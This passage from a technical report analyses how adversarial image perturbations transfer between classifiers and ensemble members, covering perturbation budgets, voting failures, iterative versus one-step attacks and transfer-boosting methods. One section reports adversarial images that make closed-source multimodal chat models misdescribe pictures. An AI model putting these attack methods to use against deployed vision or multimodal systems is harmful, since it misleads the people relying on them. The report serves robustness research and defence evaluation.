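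For every test digit and every source network, the researchers searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the source. These perturbations had an average root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel, with pixel values on a 0–1 scale. The researchers then rescaled each perturbation to 0.1 and tested the digits again.

| Source and target | Training data | Target's error, size about 0.06 | Target's error, size 0.1 |
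|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B to A | same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A to C | different halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| B to C | different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| C to A | different halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| C to B | different halves | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise to any network | – | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The average transfer rate over the six pairs rose from 10% to 56% as the perturbations grew. Random noise of the same size caused hardly any errors beyond the usual 2%, so the increase came from larger perturbations in particular directions.

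The paper calls this a 40% enlargement, but 0.1 is about two-thirds larger than 0.06. The 40% may come from dividing the difference by 0.1 instead of 0.06. The printed formula also mistakenly sets the ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation to 0.1, which would be only 0.0036 per pixel, about 17 times smaller than 0.06. The results make sense only if 0.1 is the size per pixel.

Transfer at the smaller perturbation size poorly predicted transfer at the larger one. Perturbations from B at first fooled A about as rarely as they fooled C, but after enlargement they fooled A on 96% of the digits and C on 22%. Shared training data also mattered more than shared layer sizes. A and B ended up with nearly all their weaknesses in common despite having different layer sizes, while A and C, which have the same layer sizes, remained substantially protected from each other's perturbations. With only three networks,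 this is tentative evidence about ensemble design.

Another experiment in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used three linear classifiers as sources. They were trained with increasingly strong penalties on large weights, which made them progressively harder to fool, so the smallest successful perturbations grew from 0.062 to 0.1 and then 0.14 per pixel. These perturbations fooled a sigmoid network with two hidden layers 2%, 35.9% and 48.1% of the time, while noise of size 0.3 fooled it only 5% of the time. The source changed along with the perturbation size, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. But it does show that perturbations from a source that is hard to fool may transfer well partly because a minimum-distortion attack has to make them larger.

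### Raising the budget on ImageNet networks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, plotted transfer against ε for two copies of Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier. The copies differed only in their random initial weights and the order of their training examples, like the members of a typical ensemble. For each value of ε, they attacked 1,000 images and kept those that the source classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They then counted how many of these the target also misclassified.

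One of the three attacks in the plot is PGD without a random start, with steps of 1/255. Its transfer rate rose with ε, as did those of the other two. When ε doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of images that fooled the source grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. At 16/255, the transfer rate was 46% with one copy as the source and 41% with the other, so the rates at 8/255 were below about 39% and 35%, respectively.

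Most of the drop in the source network's accuracy had already occurred at a much smaller budget. In a separate test on 50,000 images, the same attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 from 78.3% to 31.4% at 2/255, and only to 25.9% at 16/255. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 still considerably lowered the accuracy of another network that was not attacked directly.

Kurakin and colleagues increased the number of steps along with the budget, from 10 steps at 8/255 to 20 at 16/255, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of budget. Some increase was unavoidable, because with a step size of 1/255, an attack needs more steps to reach the edge of a larger budget.

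### Each image has its own threshold

These results have a simple explanation. For a given attack on member i, each image x has a threshold on each member j: the smallest budget at which the attack makes that member wrong. Call it τ_j(x), and suppose for now that a member that has gone wrong stays wrong at larger budgets. The transfer rate at budget ε is then

$$T_{ij}(\varepsilon) = \frac{\#\{x : \tau_i(x) \leq \varepsilon \ \text{and}\ \tau_j(x) \leq \varepsilon\}}{\#\{x : \tau_i(x) \leq \varepsilon\}}$$

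Once the budget is large enough to fool the source on every image, the denominator stops changing. The curve then shows the share of images whose threshold on member j is below ε, and it climbs fastest where the most thresholds lie. If most thresholds are between 6/255 and 12/255, the curve stays low until 6/255, rises steeply until 12/255, and then flattens out near 100%.

The thresholds differ because, in the linear formula, each one is a margin divided by the rate at which the attack lowers that margin, and both vary from image to image. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, a survey from 2020, takes much the same view of the top of the curve, arguing that an image pushed far enough past the boundary of its correct class would almost certainly fool other models too.

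At small budgets, the transfer rate can fall while the attack gets more dangerous, because the number of images that fool the source can grow faster than the number that fool both networks. Suppose that at 2/255 an attack fools the source on 10 images and the target on 4 of them, and at 4/255 it fools the source on 100 and the target on 30 of them. The rate drops from 40% to 30%, although the number of images that fool both networks rises from 4 to 30. The rate is higher at 2/255 because the first 10 images are the easiest for both networks to misclassify.

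How widely do thresholds vary in practice? Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures and attacked each one directly with 20 steps of PGD at five budgets. Every fall in accuracy between two budgets shows roughly how many images have their direct-attack threshold in that interval. Here are four of the networks, two convolutional and two vision transformers (networks that split an image into patches and compare the patches with one another):

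| Network | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 45.3% | 31.5% | 20.6% | 13.2% | 8.2% |
| NASNetLarge | 63.5% | 50.9% | 38.3% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 12.8% |
| ViT-Tiny/16 | 59.9% | 42.3% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| ViT-Small/16 | 67.8% | 52.1% | 36.0% | 22.5% | 13.2% | 7.4% |

For the ResNet-50, about a quarter of the images it originally classified correctly have a threshold below 1/255, and about an eighth have one above 5/255. The transformers show a similar spread. A transferred attack usually needs a larger perturbation than a direct one, so its curve should start to rise later and extend further. If every image needed a perturbation five times as large, the ResNet-50 would still classify 45.3% of images correctly at 5/255 and 8.2% at 25/255. The factor actually differs between images, which spreads the thresholds out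 even more.

Measured transfer can fall as the budget grows, because a member that was fooled at a smaller budget can classify the image correctly again at a larger one. ResNet-152 did this on the photograph that Liu and colleagues moved along the gradient of VGG-16. PGD may also raise and lower different pixels at 8/255 than at 4/255, rather than simply doubling the perturbation. The enlargement experiments avoid this problem because they keep the direction fixed.

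### The vote fails before the last member does

For a majority vote, the median threshold is the important one. Suppose an attack on one of five members fools the source at 2/255 and the others at 5/255, 8/255, 11/255 and 19/255. The majority becomes wrong at 8/255, when the third member is fooled. The last member stays correct until the budget is more than twice that size, but its vote can no longer change the result.

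The same thing happens over many images. The earlier five-member example, with a transfer rate of 10%, extends to any rate p. If the source is always wrong and the other four members fail independently, the chance that at least two of them fail, which loses the vote, and the chance that all of them fail are

$$P(\text{vote fails}) = 1 - (1-p)^4 - 4p(1-p)^3, \qquad P(\text{all five wrong}) = p^4$$

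| Transfer rate to each member | Majority wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 25% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 69% | 6% |
| 75% | 95% | 32% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 66% |

At low transfer rates, the vote fails less often than a typical member. Once the transfer rate p passes about 25%, it fails more often, because the source is already wrong, which accounts for one of the two errors the ensemble can tolerate. The vote fails half the time when p is 39%, while all members are fooled half the time only when p is 84%. In real ensembles, some images are easy for every member to misclassify, which brings the two curves closer together.

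Szegedy and colleagues didn't combine their three networks, but we can estimate a range for how a majority vote would have performed from their error rates. When the attack targets A with the smallest perturbations, at least two of the three networks are wrong on 26% to 32% of the digits, and all three are wrong on no more than 6%. When the perturbations are enlarged to 0.1, at least two are wrong on 98% to 100%, and all three on 41% to 43%. At that size, a majority vote would almost never be correct, although C still gets more than half of the digits right.

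Liang and Samavi (2021), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, tested a vote among 50 small convolutional networks. They trained each MNIST network on its own 1,100 images and all 50 CIFAR-10 networks on the same 45,000. They then ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on every network, using 15 images from each dataset and targeting each of the nine wrong labels, which gave 9 × 50 × 15 = 6,750 altered images per dataset. They measured each perturbation's ℓ2 length as a share of the original image's, sorted the results into 40 bins by this relative size, and counted for each bin how many networks' predictions changed and how often the vote changed.

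| Outcome of the vote | MNIST: share of images | MNIST: average perturbation | CIFAR-10: share of images | CIFAR-10: average perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.5% | 16.0% | 89.3% | 4.2% |
| The attacker's chosen label | 3.0% | 15.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Another wrong label | 6.5% | 22.6% | 9.3% | 4.7% |

Without an attack, the ensemble's vote was right on all 15 digits and on 14 of the 15 photographs, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by about ten percentage points on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. Such small drops are to be expected when an attack stops soon after it fools the source network.

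On MNIST, the perturbations that led the vote to some other wrong label were on average 41% larger than those it withstood. This fits the threshold account but is weak evidence for it. The attack searches for the smallest change that works, so a large perturbation usually means that the image started far from the chosen label. Perturbation size therefore varies with the difficulty of the image, and 15 images are too few to separate the two.

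The average of 1.0% in the CIFAR-10 column probably comes from one photograph that was misclassified from the start, rather than from very small perturbations spreading a chosen label through the ensemble. Whenever the attacker's chosen label was the wrong label that a network already gave, the attack did not need to change the image. That photograph alone could account for 50 of the 92 images in this group.

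### Why a chosen wrong label needs a larger budget

A member misclassifies an input as soon as any wrong class scores higher than the correct one. It outputs a wrong label chosen by the attacker only when that label scores higher than every other class. Any perturbation that produces the chosen label also causes an error, so the threshold for the chosen label is at least as high as the threshold for an error.

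An invented example shows how far apart they can be. A target member gives a photograph a score of 10 for "dog", 7 for "cat" and 4 for "frog". An attack on another member tries to produce "frog". For each 1/255 of budget, it lowers the target's score for "dog" by 0.5, raises "cat" by 0.1 and raises "frog" by 0.4:

$$z_{\text{dog}} = 10 - 0.5\varepsilon, \qquad z_{\text{cat}} = 7 + 0.1\varepsilon, \qquad z_{\text{frog}} = 4 + 0.4\varepsilon$$

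"Cat" overtakes "dog" at 5/255, and the member misclassifies the image from then on. "Frog", the attacker's target, doesn't overtake "cat" until 10/255. Between these budgets, the attack transfers as an error but doesn't produce the target label. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) describes this outcome, in which the second network predicts neither the correct class nor the attacker's. It calls the success of targeted transfer on ImageNet "abysmally lower" than that of ordinary transfer.

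The choice of label also affects the direction of the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues tested an attack that pushes each image towards the class to which the source assigns the lowest probability. At 16/255, it fooled the source on more than 99% of images, but only 13% to 15% of those successful images caused any error in the other copy of Inception v3, compared with 41% to 46% for the attack that simply raised the loss.

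The threshold also rises if the test for an error is stricter. Kurakin and colleagues also counted how often the correct class dropped out of the target's five highest-scoring classes. By that measure, the loss-raising attack transferred at a rate of only 15% or 16% between the same two copies. Two studies can therefore report very different rates at the same ε if one counts only top-five errors and the other counts any error.

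To make the vote return one particular label, an attacker must get several members to reach their higher thresholds for that label at once. In Liang and Samavi's experiment, the vote changed to the chosen label less often than to another wrong label on both datasets. More members should reach these higher thresholds as the budget grows, which is consistent with Waseda and colleagues' finding that identical mistakes become more common on CIFAR-10 at larger budgets.

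### Perturbations of equal size can transfer differently

An experiment by Chen and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Regularized Ensembles and Transferability in Adversarial Learning*, shows that perturbation size does not fully explain transfer. They trained ten versions of ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different penalties on large weights. They formed every possible ensemble of one to eight members from eight of these networks, attacked each ensemble with DeepFool, and tested the perturbations on the other two networks. Perturbations from larger ensembles transferred more often, but they were also larger, so either ensemble size or perturbation size could explain the increase.

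To find out, they enlarged all the perturbations to the same average size, 2.37 per pixel, which was the average for the eight-member ensemble. The perturbations from larger ensembles still transferred more often. Chen and Vorobeychik suggest that adding up the gradients of several networks partly cancels the features peculiar to one network and leaves features that are more widely shared. These perturbations lower an unseen network's margin more per unit of size, so at the same size they cross more decision boundaries.

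They nevertheless recommend enlarging the perturbation as a faster alternative for an attacker. Multiplying an existing perturbation by a constant takes much less time than computing one from many networks, and each additional network helped less as the number increased to 18.

The same study also shows that perturbations transfer little when they are not enlarged. DeepFool perturbations transferred poorly between three ResNet-20s whose penalty strengths were 5, 4.999999 and 4.9999999, differences too small to matter in themselves. Waseda and colleagues found similarly poor transfer between two saved versions of a single network.

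A better perturbation direction can improve transfer as much as a larger budget does. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) attacked a ResNet-50 at budgets from 4/255 to 14/255 with a standard iterative attack and with a version that favours the local regularity of natural images. At 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, the improved attack transferred better than the standard attack did with a budget 2/255 larger. Results at the same budget are therefore comparable only if the attacks are the same.

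### Measurements on newer models

Recent studies mostly agree that transfer increases with ε, though few of them resemble an attack on one member of an ensemble. The clearest numbers come from multimodal chat models, which answer questions about images. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tried to make GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash describe one image as if it were another, using 100 pairs of images and a fixed 300 steps:

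| Budget | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

The rate rises by 24, 32 and 20 points with successive doublings of the budget. This slow start, steep middle and slower finish is expected when thresholds cluster around a typical value. Per unit of ε, the rise is steepest between 4/255 and 8/255. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) found the same slow start in multimodal models. The rate at which attacks produced the attacker's chosen result was near zero for every model at 4/255 and much higher at 16/255. Both studies counted an attack as successful only if it produced the chosen result, so smaller budgets are probably enough to cause other errors in those models.

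The pattern also holds outside images. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) computed perturbations from publicly available networks for brain recordings (EEG) and tested them on private classifiers built from those networks. When only a final layer was trained on top of the public network, balanced accuracy (which gives each class equal weight) averaged 34.7% at ε = 0.05, 25.5% at 0.10 and 21.6% at 0.20. Across all 36 configurations, including those that retrained the whole network, balanced accuracy fell with each increase in ε in 35. In the exception, it was lower at 0.10 than at 0.20. These classifiers have far more in common with the source network than independently trained ensemble members would, so these figures don't carry over to ensembles.

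Evidence on vision transformers is thinner. *DRIFT* (2025) ran PGD against a ViT-B/16 protected by a defence that the attack didn't account for. Accuracy fell gradually, from 76.1% at 2/255 to 68.3% at 8/255 and 58.6% at 20/255. This resembles transfer in that the perturbation has to survive a change the attacker didn't plan for, but there is only one underlying network. Awad and colleagues measured transfer between separately trained networks, including transformers, but only at 16/255. At that size, perturbations from small, ordinarily trained networks reduced the average accuracy of larger ones to 32.9%.

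*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), a large study, seems to contradict the results above. It tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on medical images at five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. For the transformers, the correlation between the success rate and the ℓ2 size of the perturbation was 0.01, which seems to imply that a budget sixteen times larger made no difference.

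The likely reason is that the networks were trained on ImageNet but not on the medical classes. Curl and colleagues count every image that a network misclassifies after the attack as a success, including images it already misclassified beforehand. A network that never learned the tissue types would misclassify most slides even without an attack, so the success rate would start close to 100% and could barely rise. The study therefore provides little evidence about how transfer depends on ε.

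Several of the findings in this section rest on old or small networks. Only work from 2013 and 2018, on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, changed the size of a perturbation while keeping its direction fixed. The analysis of an ensemble's vote by perturbation size used networks that averaged 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below current standards. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also used small MNIST classifiers when they varied ε. The measurement closest to a modern ensemble dates from 2016 and used two copies of a convolutional ImageNet network with different random seeds. Vision transformers trained from different seeds probably follow the same kind of curve, because the threshold argument doesn't depend on the architecture, but the perturbation size at which their curve rises is an open question.

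### When the image itself has changed

When ε is large enough, attack success no longer measures the weaknesses of networks, because the image no longer clearly matches its label. There is no single ε at which this happens. Curl and colleagues call 2/255 nearly imperceptible and 32/255 clearly visible. At 32/255, each pixel value can move in either direction by about an eighth of the range from black to white. Between 2/255 and 32/255, visibility depends on the photograph. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that at 8/255 some perturbations were barely noticeable and others were easier to see. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) found that fine detail begins to degrade at 16/255 while the main outlines stay recognisable.

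A visible perturbation isn't a problem in itself, because a network that outputs "cat" is still wrong if anyone can see that the picture shows a dog. Lost detail is more serious, though how much it matters depends on the classes. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, so a change that blurs the texture of the fur may remove information that every classifier needs to tell them apart. The same change would hardly matter for telling a dog from a plane.

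Random noise of at least equal size gives a rough check on whether perturbations transfer simply because they damage the image. On MNIST, noise of 0.3 per pixel, three times the size of the enlarged perturbations, fooled the sigmoid networks at most 5% of the time, so damage to the digits can't explain transfer rates of 96% and 98%. For the large perturbations that Liu and colleagues used on ImageNet photographs, noise of the same size fooled the networks on up to a third of the images, so damage may explain a fair part of the transfer.

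A comparison with noise can't detect the opposite problem, where a perturbation adds real content from another class. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that stronger perturbations, which transfer across many settings, have sometimes looked more meaningful to people. If an attack has drawn something like a cat's face onto the dog, it isn't much of a mistake for all five members to answer "cat". Checking for this requires people to label the altered images.

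According to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), transfer attacks used to be tested most often with a budget of 16/255, but strong attacks now succeed relatively easily at that size, so recent work has shifted to 8/255 and even 4/255. These smaller budgets are on the lower part of the curve, where a small difference in ε or in the attack can change the transfer rate a great deal.

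## What more optimisation does to transfer

At a fixed ε, more PGD steps make an attack more effective against the source member but can make it less effective against the others. Kurakin and colleagues found this pattern when they compared one-step and iterative attacks at 16/255 on four ImageNet classifiers: two copies of Inception v3 with different random seeds, a third Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the larger Inception v4. The table gives the range over the four sources for attacks on the source itself, and over the twelve source-target pairs for transfer.

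| Attack | Source's error, all images | Transfer rate, images that fooled the source | Target's error, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| PGD without a random start, 20 steps | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| The same, towards the least likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

FGSM's advantage nearly disappears in the last column. FGSM fools the source on fewer images, probably the easier ones, which raises its transfer rate. We can estimate how many of the 1,000 images fool both copies of Inception v3. The networks misclassify about 220 images without any attack. FGSM on the first copy adds about 430 errors, of which 56%, or about 240, transfer. PGD adds about 560, of which 46%, or about 260, transfer. When the second copy is the source, the estimates are 255 for FGSM and 235 for PGD. PGD's extra steps therefore fool the source on over 100 more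 images, but about the same number fool both copies.

FGSM outperformed PGD more clearly under the stricter test, in which the correct class must drop out of the target's top five. Between the two copies, FGSM caused such errors on 28% and 29% of all images, compared with 17% and 19% for PGD.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, ran a much larger comparison on 18 ImageNet classifiers, with 306 source–target pairs. They attacked images from a common set of 1,000, left out those the source already misclassified, and included failed attacks when they computed transfer. FGSM transferred best, followed by the iterative version. A larger ε improved FGSM's transfer. The iterative attack usually transferred better with fewer iterations, at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the 0–1 scale.

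These budgets are very large (0.3 is about 77/255), so the images may have lost much of their content. VGG networks were the best sources under every attack. At 0.3, the iterative attack transferred close to 100% of the time between VGG networks of different depths and within the ResNet and DenseNet families, but often much less between families. An attacker's extra steps may therefore do little to protect an ensemble whose members share a design.

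The other two attacks in the study, Carlini and Wagner's and a variant that also penalises the sum of the pixel changes, transferred worst. Both take many optimisation steps but also look for small perturbations, so their low transfer rates don't isolate the effect of more optimisation.

### Source-specific directions or shorter perturbations?

Kurakin and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's parameters. The first gradient may point partly towards features that several networks use. Once the source network misclassifies the input, later steps keep raising its loss and increasingly follow curvature in its loss surface that other networks don't share.

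An invented example shows how much transfer this could cost. The target is linear, with 100 weights of size 1/100. The source's first gradient calls for changes that lower the target's margin on 60 pixels and raise it on 40. FGSM therefore lowers the target's margin by 0.2ε. A ten-step attack with steps of ε/10 does equally well for two steps, but its later gradients help on only 52 pixels and hurt on 48. The total fall is

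$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10}\,(2 \times 0.20 + 8 \times 0.04) = 0.072\,\varepsilon$$

The target now needs nearly three times the budget to fail, even though every step raised the source's loss.

A simpler explanation, though, is that the ten-step perturbation is shorter. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε, which gives the largest ℓ2 length that the ℓ∞ budget allows. Ten steps of ε/10 move a pixel that far only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. A pixel with seven steps up and three down ends at 0.4ε. If all the signs were random, the whole perturbation would have about 32% of FGSM's ℓ2 length. A shorter perturbation has less effect on the target even if its direction is just as good.

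Overfitting gives the perturbation a worse direction for transfer, and sign reversals reduce its length. Su and colleagues took T steps of size ε/T, so both effects could have contributed to their result. They do not report the ℓ2 lengths of the transferred perturbations.

The experiment by Kurakin and colleagues gave pixels more room to recover from reversals. With 20 steps of 1/255 and a budget of 16/255, a pixel can take two steps backwards and still reach the edge of the budget. FGSM had almost no advantage when they counted all images, as the length explanation would predict.

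A perturbation's direction also affects how well it transfers. In tests of ten-step attacks at 16/255, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* found that adding momentum made the iterative attack transfer better than FGSM to all seven undefended target networks. The momentum attack's perturbations can't be longer than FGSM's under the same budget, apart from small differences where pixels reach black or white, so they must transfer better because of their direction.

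A cleaner test would take the finished PGD perturbation, keep the sign of each pixel's change, and set the size of each change to ε. If the result transferred as well as FGSM, the PGD perturbation's shorter length would explain the gap; if it still transferred worse, the direction would explain it. None of these three studies reports this comparison, so how much each cause contributes remains unknown.

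### Remedies for overfitting

Momentum keeps a running total of the gradients and follows that total instead of the latest gradient alone. With μ for the weight of the past, η for the step size and P for the projection, the update is

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = P\big(x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, prevents one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. Suppose μ = 1 and a pixel's rescaled gradients over four steps are 3, 2, −1 and −1, in some small unit. The running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 3, so momentum moves the pixel up at every step, while plain PGD moves it up twice and down twice. Momentum should therefore help by averaging out directions that matter only at one point on the path and by avoiding reversals that shorten the perturbation.

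An attacker can also average gradients over altered copies of the image. At each step, the attack might resize the copies, shift them, change their brightness or mix in a little of another image. A flaw that depends on the exact position of a few pixels may disappear when the image shifts, but features that the source still uses after the alteration remain in the average. Other networks are more likely to use those features too. Averaging over randomly noisy copies of the current image works in a similar way.

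A third approach looks for a flat region of the loss, where the loss stays high if the image changes slightly. The idea comes from network training, where researchers have linked flat minima of the training loss to better performance on new data. In an attack, the image corresponds to the trained weights, the source to the training data, and the other networks to the test data. A flat region leaves more room for the small differences between networks' loss surfaces that could make an attack at a narrow peak fail on a second network.

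### The 2026 benchmark

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reviews more than 100 transfer attacks and tests many of them under shared settings. The single-source tests use 1,000 ImageNet-compatible photographs, usually with a ResNet-50 as the source, a maximum perturbation of 16/255, and ten steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks. The targets include three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. The paper has no separate entry for PGD, but it includes iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), which is PGD without a random start.

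The last column below averages the seven undefended targets, while the benchmark's own averages also include the source and the defences. All figures are error rates over all images, so they include any mistakes the networks would make without an attack.

| Attack | Main addition | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Average of seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | None | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
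| FGSM | One full step instead of ten | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| DIM | Random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 50.9% |
| PGN | Search for flat regions | 98.7% | 88.7% | 50.1% | 75.7% |
| MEF | Search for flat regions, with worst-case neighbours | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| OPS | Random transformations and perturbations | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.5% |

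In the benchmark's comparison of gradient-based attacks, plain iteration had the lowest average success rate across the targets, although it fooled the source on almost every image. FGSM fooled the source only half as often but had a higher success rate on each of the seven targets. The selection effect in Kurakin and colleagues' transfer rates can't explain this difference, because the benchmark counts all images.

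Plain PGD can therefore make a group of networks look much safer than it is. Attacking the ResNet-50 with I-FGSM causes errors on 36.5% of images for VGG-16, while OPS causes errors on 98.8% with the same source and budget. Several single-member results earlier in this report, including the transfer matrix for the 15 MNIST networks, come from plain PGD. An attacker with access to the same member could probably do better. How much better is uncertain for ensembles whose members differ only in their random seeds, because the benchmark tests transfer between different architectures and uses a large budget.

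The improvement was smaller on an adversarially trained target. Its error rate was 39.7% under I-FGSM, 47.6% under MEF and 60.9% under OPS. The target may misclassify many of the photographs even without an attack. A better transfer attack doesn't remove all the benefit of making an ensemble member robust.

Some published improvements also disappeared when the benchmark compared methods under the same settings. VMI-FGSM, which adjusts each gradient using nearby points, averages 54.6% on the seven targets, while two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, average 31.5% and 37.7%. AI-FGTM does worse than ordinary momentum. Papers on image transformations have also compared their attacks with gradient-based ones, which generally transfer less well, rather than with the best earlier transformation attack.

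Even a fixed step count doesn't make the comparison fair, because some attacks compute many gradients per step. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* recommends that papers report the number of gradients computed. It also recommends saving altered images in an ordinary file format before testing them, since rounding the pixel values can change the result. Finally, it recommends using current network weights, since newer ResNet weights are more robust.

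### Is flatness the reason?

Two papers from late 2025 improve on the earlier search for flat regions, but neither shows that flatness by itself causes transfer. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* that the loss must be high as well as flat. A low plateau may be stable on the source network but leave the image close to another network's decision boundary.

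Their attack computes gradients at 20 sampled points around the image at each step, then follows the average with momentum. They compared three ways of choosing those points, using a ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255:

| How the attack chooses the points | Success on the ResNet-50 | Average success on eight other networks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 97.3% | 63.7% |
| Along the sum of the gradients at the previous points | 97.5% | 58.8% |
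| Along the gradient at the last point only | 99.3% | 79.9% |

All three rules use the same number of gradients, so the amount of computation doesn't explain the differences. Following the summed gradients made the samples too similar, according to Niu and colleagues. Following only the latest gradient kept them varied while still leading the attack towards higher loss.

Other results from the same paper suggest that averaging accounts for much of the improvement. On the same eight networks, momentum without extra sampling succeeded on 28.6% of images. Averaging gradients at random nearby points raised this to 63.7%, and PGN, which explicitly favours flat regions, was only about 10 points higher, at 73.8%. But random sampling also flattened the loss surface, so these results can't fully separate the effect of flatness from that of removing source-specific directions.

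Comparing PGN with gradient-guided sampling suggests that flatness alone does not explain transfer. In the loss plots of Niu and colleagues, PGN reaches a flat region with a lower peak, while their own attack, gradient-guided sampling, reaches a higher peak and transfers more often.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem, which is that the gradients close to an image can be small even though the loss changes sharply a little further away. Its attack therefore accounts for both the largest change in loss near the image and the largest gradient there. With Inception v3 as the source, the attack fooled six other convolutional networks on 87.7% to 95.4% of images, compared with 81.6% to 90.5% for PGN. It used 80 gradients per step, or 800 per image, while plain I-FGSM needs ten per image.

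Zhang and colleagues support their method with a bound on the attack's performance against the target. The bound depends on the loss on the source, how flat that loss is around the image, and the largest difference between the two networks' losses nearby. Flattening the source loss does not reduce that difference. If the source and target respond to different features, the bound can be too loose to guarantee any transfer.

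Much of the improvement in their experiments may come from averaging gradients rather than from greater flatness. The attack performed much worse when it followed only the original combination of loss and flatness. After about seven of its ten steps, the combined gradient could change sign and lead the attack away from higher loss. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding the ordinary gradients from three neighbouring points. Their direct evidence of greater flatness consists of loss plots for a few images.

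Flatness also depends on the scale of the source's logits, which does not affect its decisions. Comparing flatness across sources without accounting for this scale is therefore a poor way to predict which source's perturbations will transfer.

### Why a chosen label takes more work

A one-step attack rarely produces a particular wrong label, even on the source model. In tests by Su and colleagues, FGSM produced the chosen label there less than 3% of the time at every budget, and a larger ε lowered the rate. Ten iterations succeeded much more often. An iterative attack can still change direction after it leaves the correct class.

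Success on the source network is still a poor predictor of targeted transfer. Niu and colleagues found that a momentum attack on a ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on 98.1% of images. On the eight other networks, the rate was between 0% and 0.2%. Gradient-guided sampling raised the rate to 28.6% on a DenseNet-121, but only to between 3.4% and 8.6% on the other seven.

The usual cross-entropy loss is part of the cause, because its gradient shrinks towards zero as the source model becomes confident in the target label. The loss −z_t, where z_t is the target class's logit, has a constant slope with respect to z_t, so the attack continues to raise that logit.

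*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* uses 300 steps instead of ten when testing attacks that aim for a chosen label. The loss that directly raises the chosen label's logit succeeded on 57.2% of images on the ResNet-50 source and averaged 14.6% on the seven undefended targets. Po+Trip, which measures the distance to the chosen label differently, succeeded on 100% of images on the source but averaged only 6.4% on the targets. Clean Feature Mixup, which combines the image's internal features with those of unaltered images during the attack, reached 99.1% on the source and averaged 47.6% on the targets, so an attack can transfer well without losing success on the source.

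These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the extra 290 steps. The benchmark never varies only the step count, and its targeted attacks differ from the ones Niu and colleagues ran for ten steps. More steps probably help when the loss and the altered copies keep adding features of the chosen class, but not when the attack is only making the source model more confident.

L2T has the highest targeted average in the benchmark, 77.6% across the seven targets. It selects a new combination of image transformations at each step and was originally designed for attacks without a chosen label. Everywhere Attack, described in the benchmark's text as the best method in its group, averages 54.0%.

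## Attacks on all members at once

An attacker who knows every member doesn't have to compute a perturbation from one of them and hope that it transfers. A low transfer rate means only that perturbations computed from one member usually leave the others right. It doesn't mean that no small perturbation fools them all. Write δᵢ for the perturbation that an attack computes from member i, and f_j for the label that member j gives. For an image x with correct label y, the two claims are

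$$\text{No transfer:}\quad f_j(x+\delta_i) = y \;\text{ for every } j \neq i$$

$$\text{No shared perturbation:}\quad \text{for every } \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon, \; f_j(x+\delta) = y \;\text{ for at least one } j$$

An experimenter can test whether perturbations transfer between the members of a five-network ensemble by running five attacks per image, one on each member. A failed attack on all five at once cannot prove that no shared perturbation exists, because the attack does not check every point in the allowed region.

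In the 20-pixel ensemble, three linear members have equal margins and weights of equal size, but their weights all have the same sign only on pixels 14 to 20. The average of the three weights is positive on every pixel, so an attack on the averaged score lowers all 20 pixels. An attacker who wants something else should change fewer:

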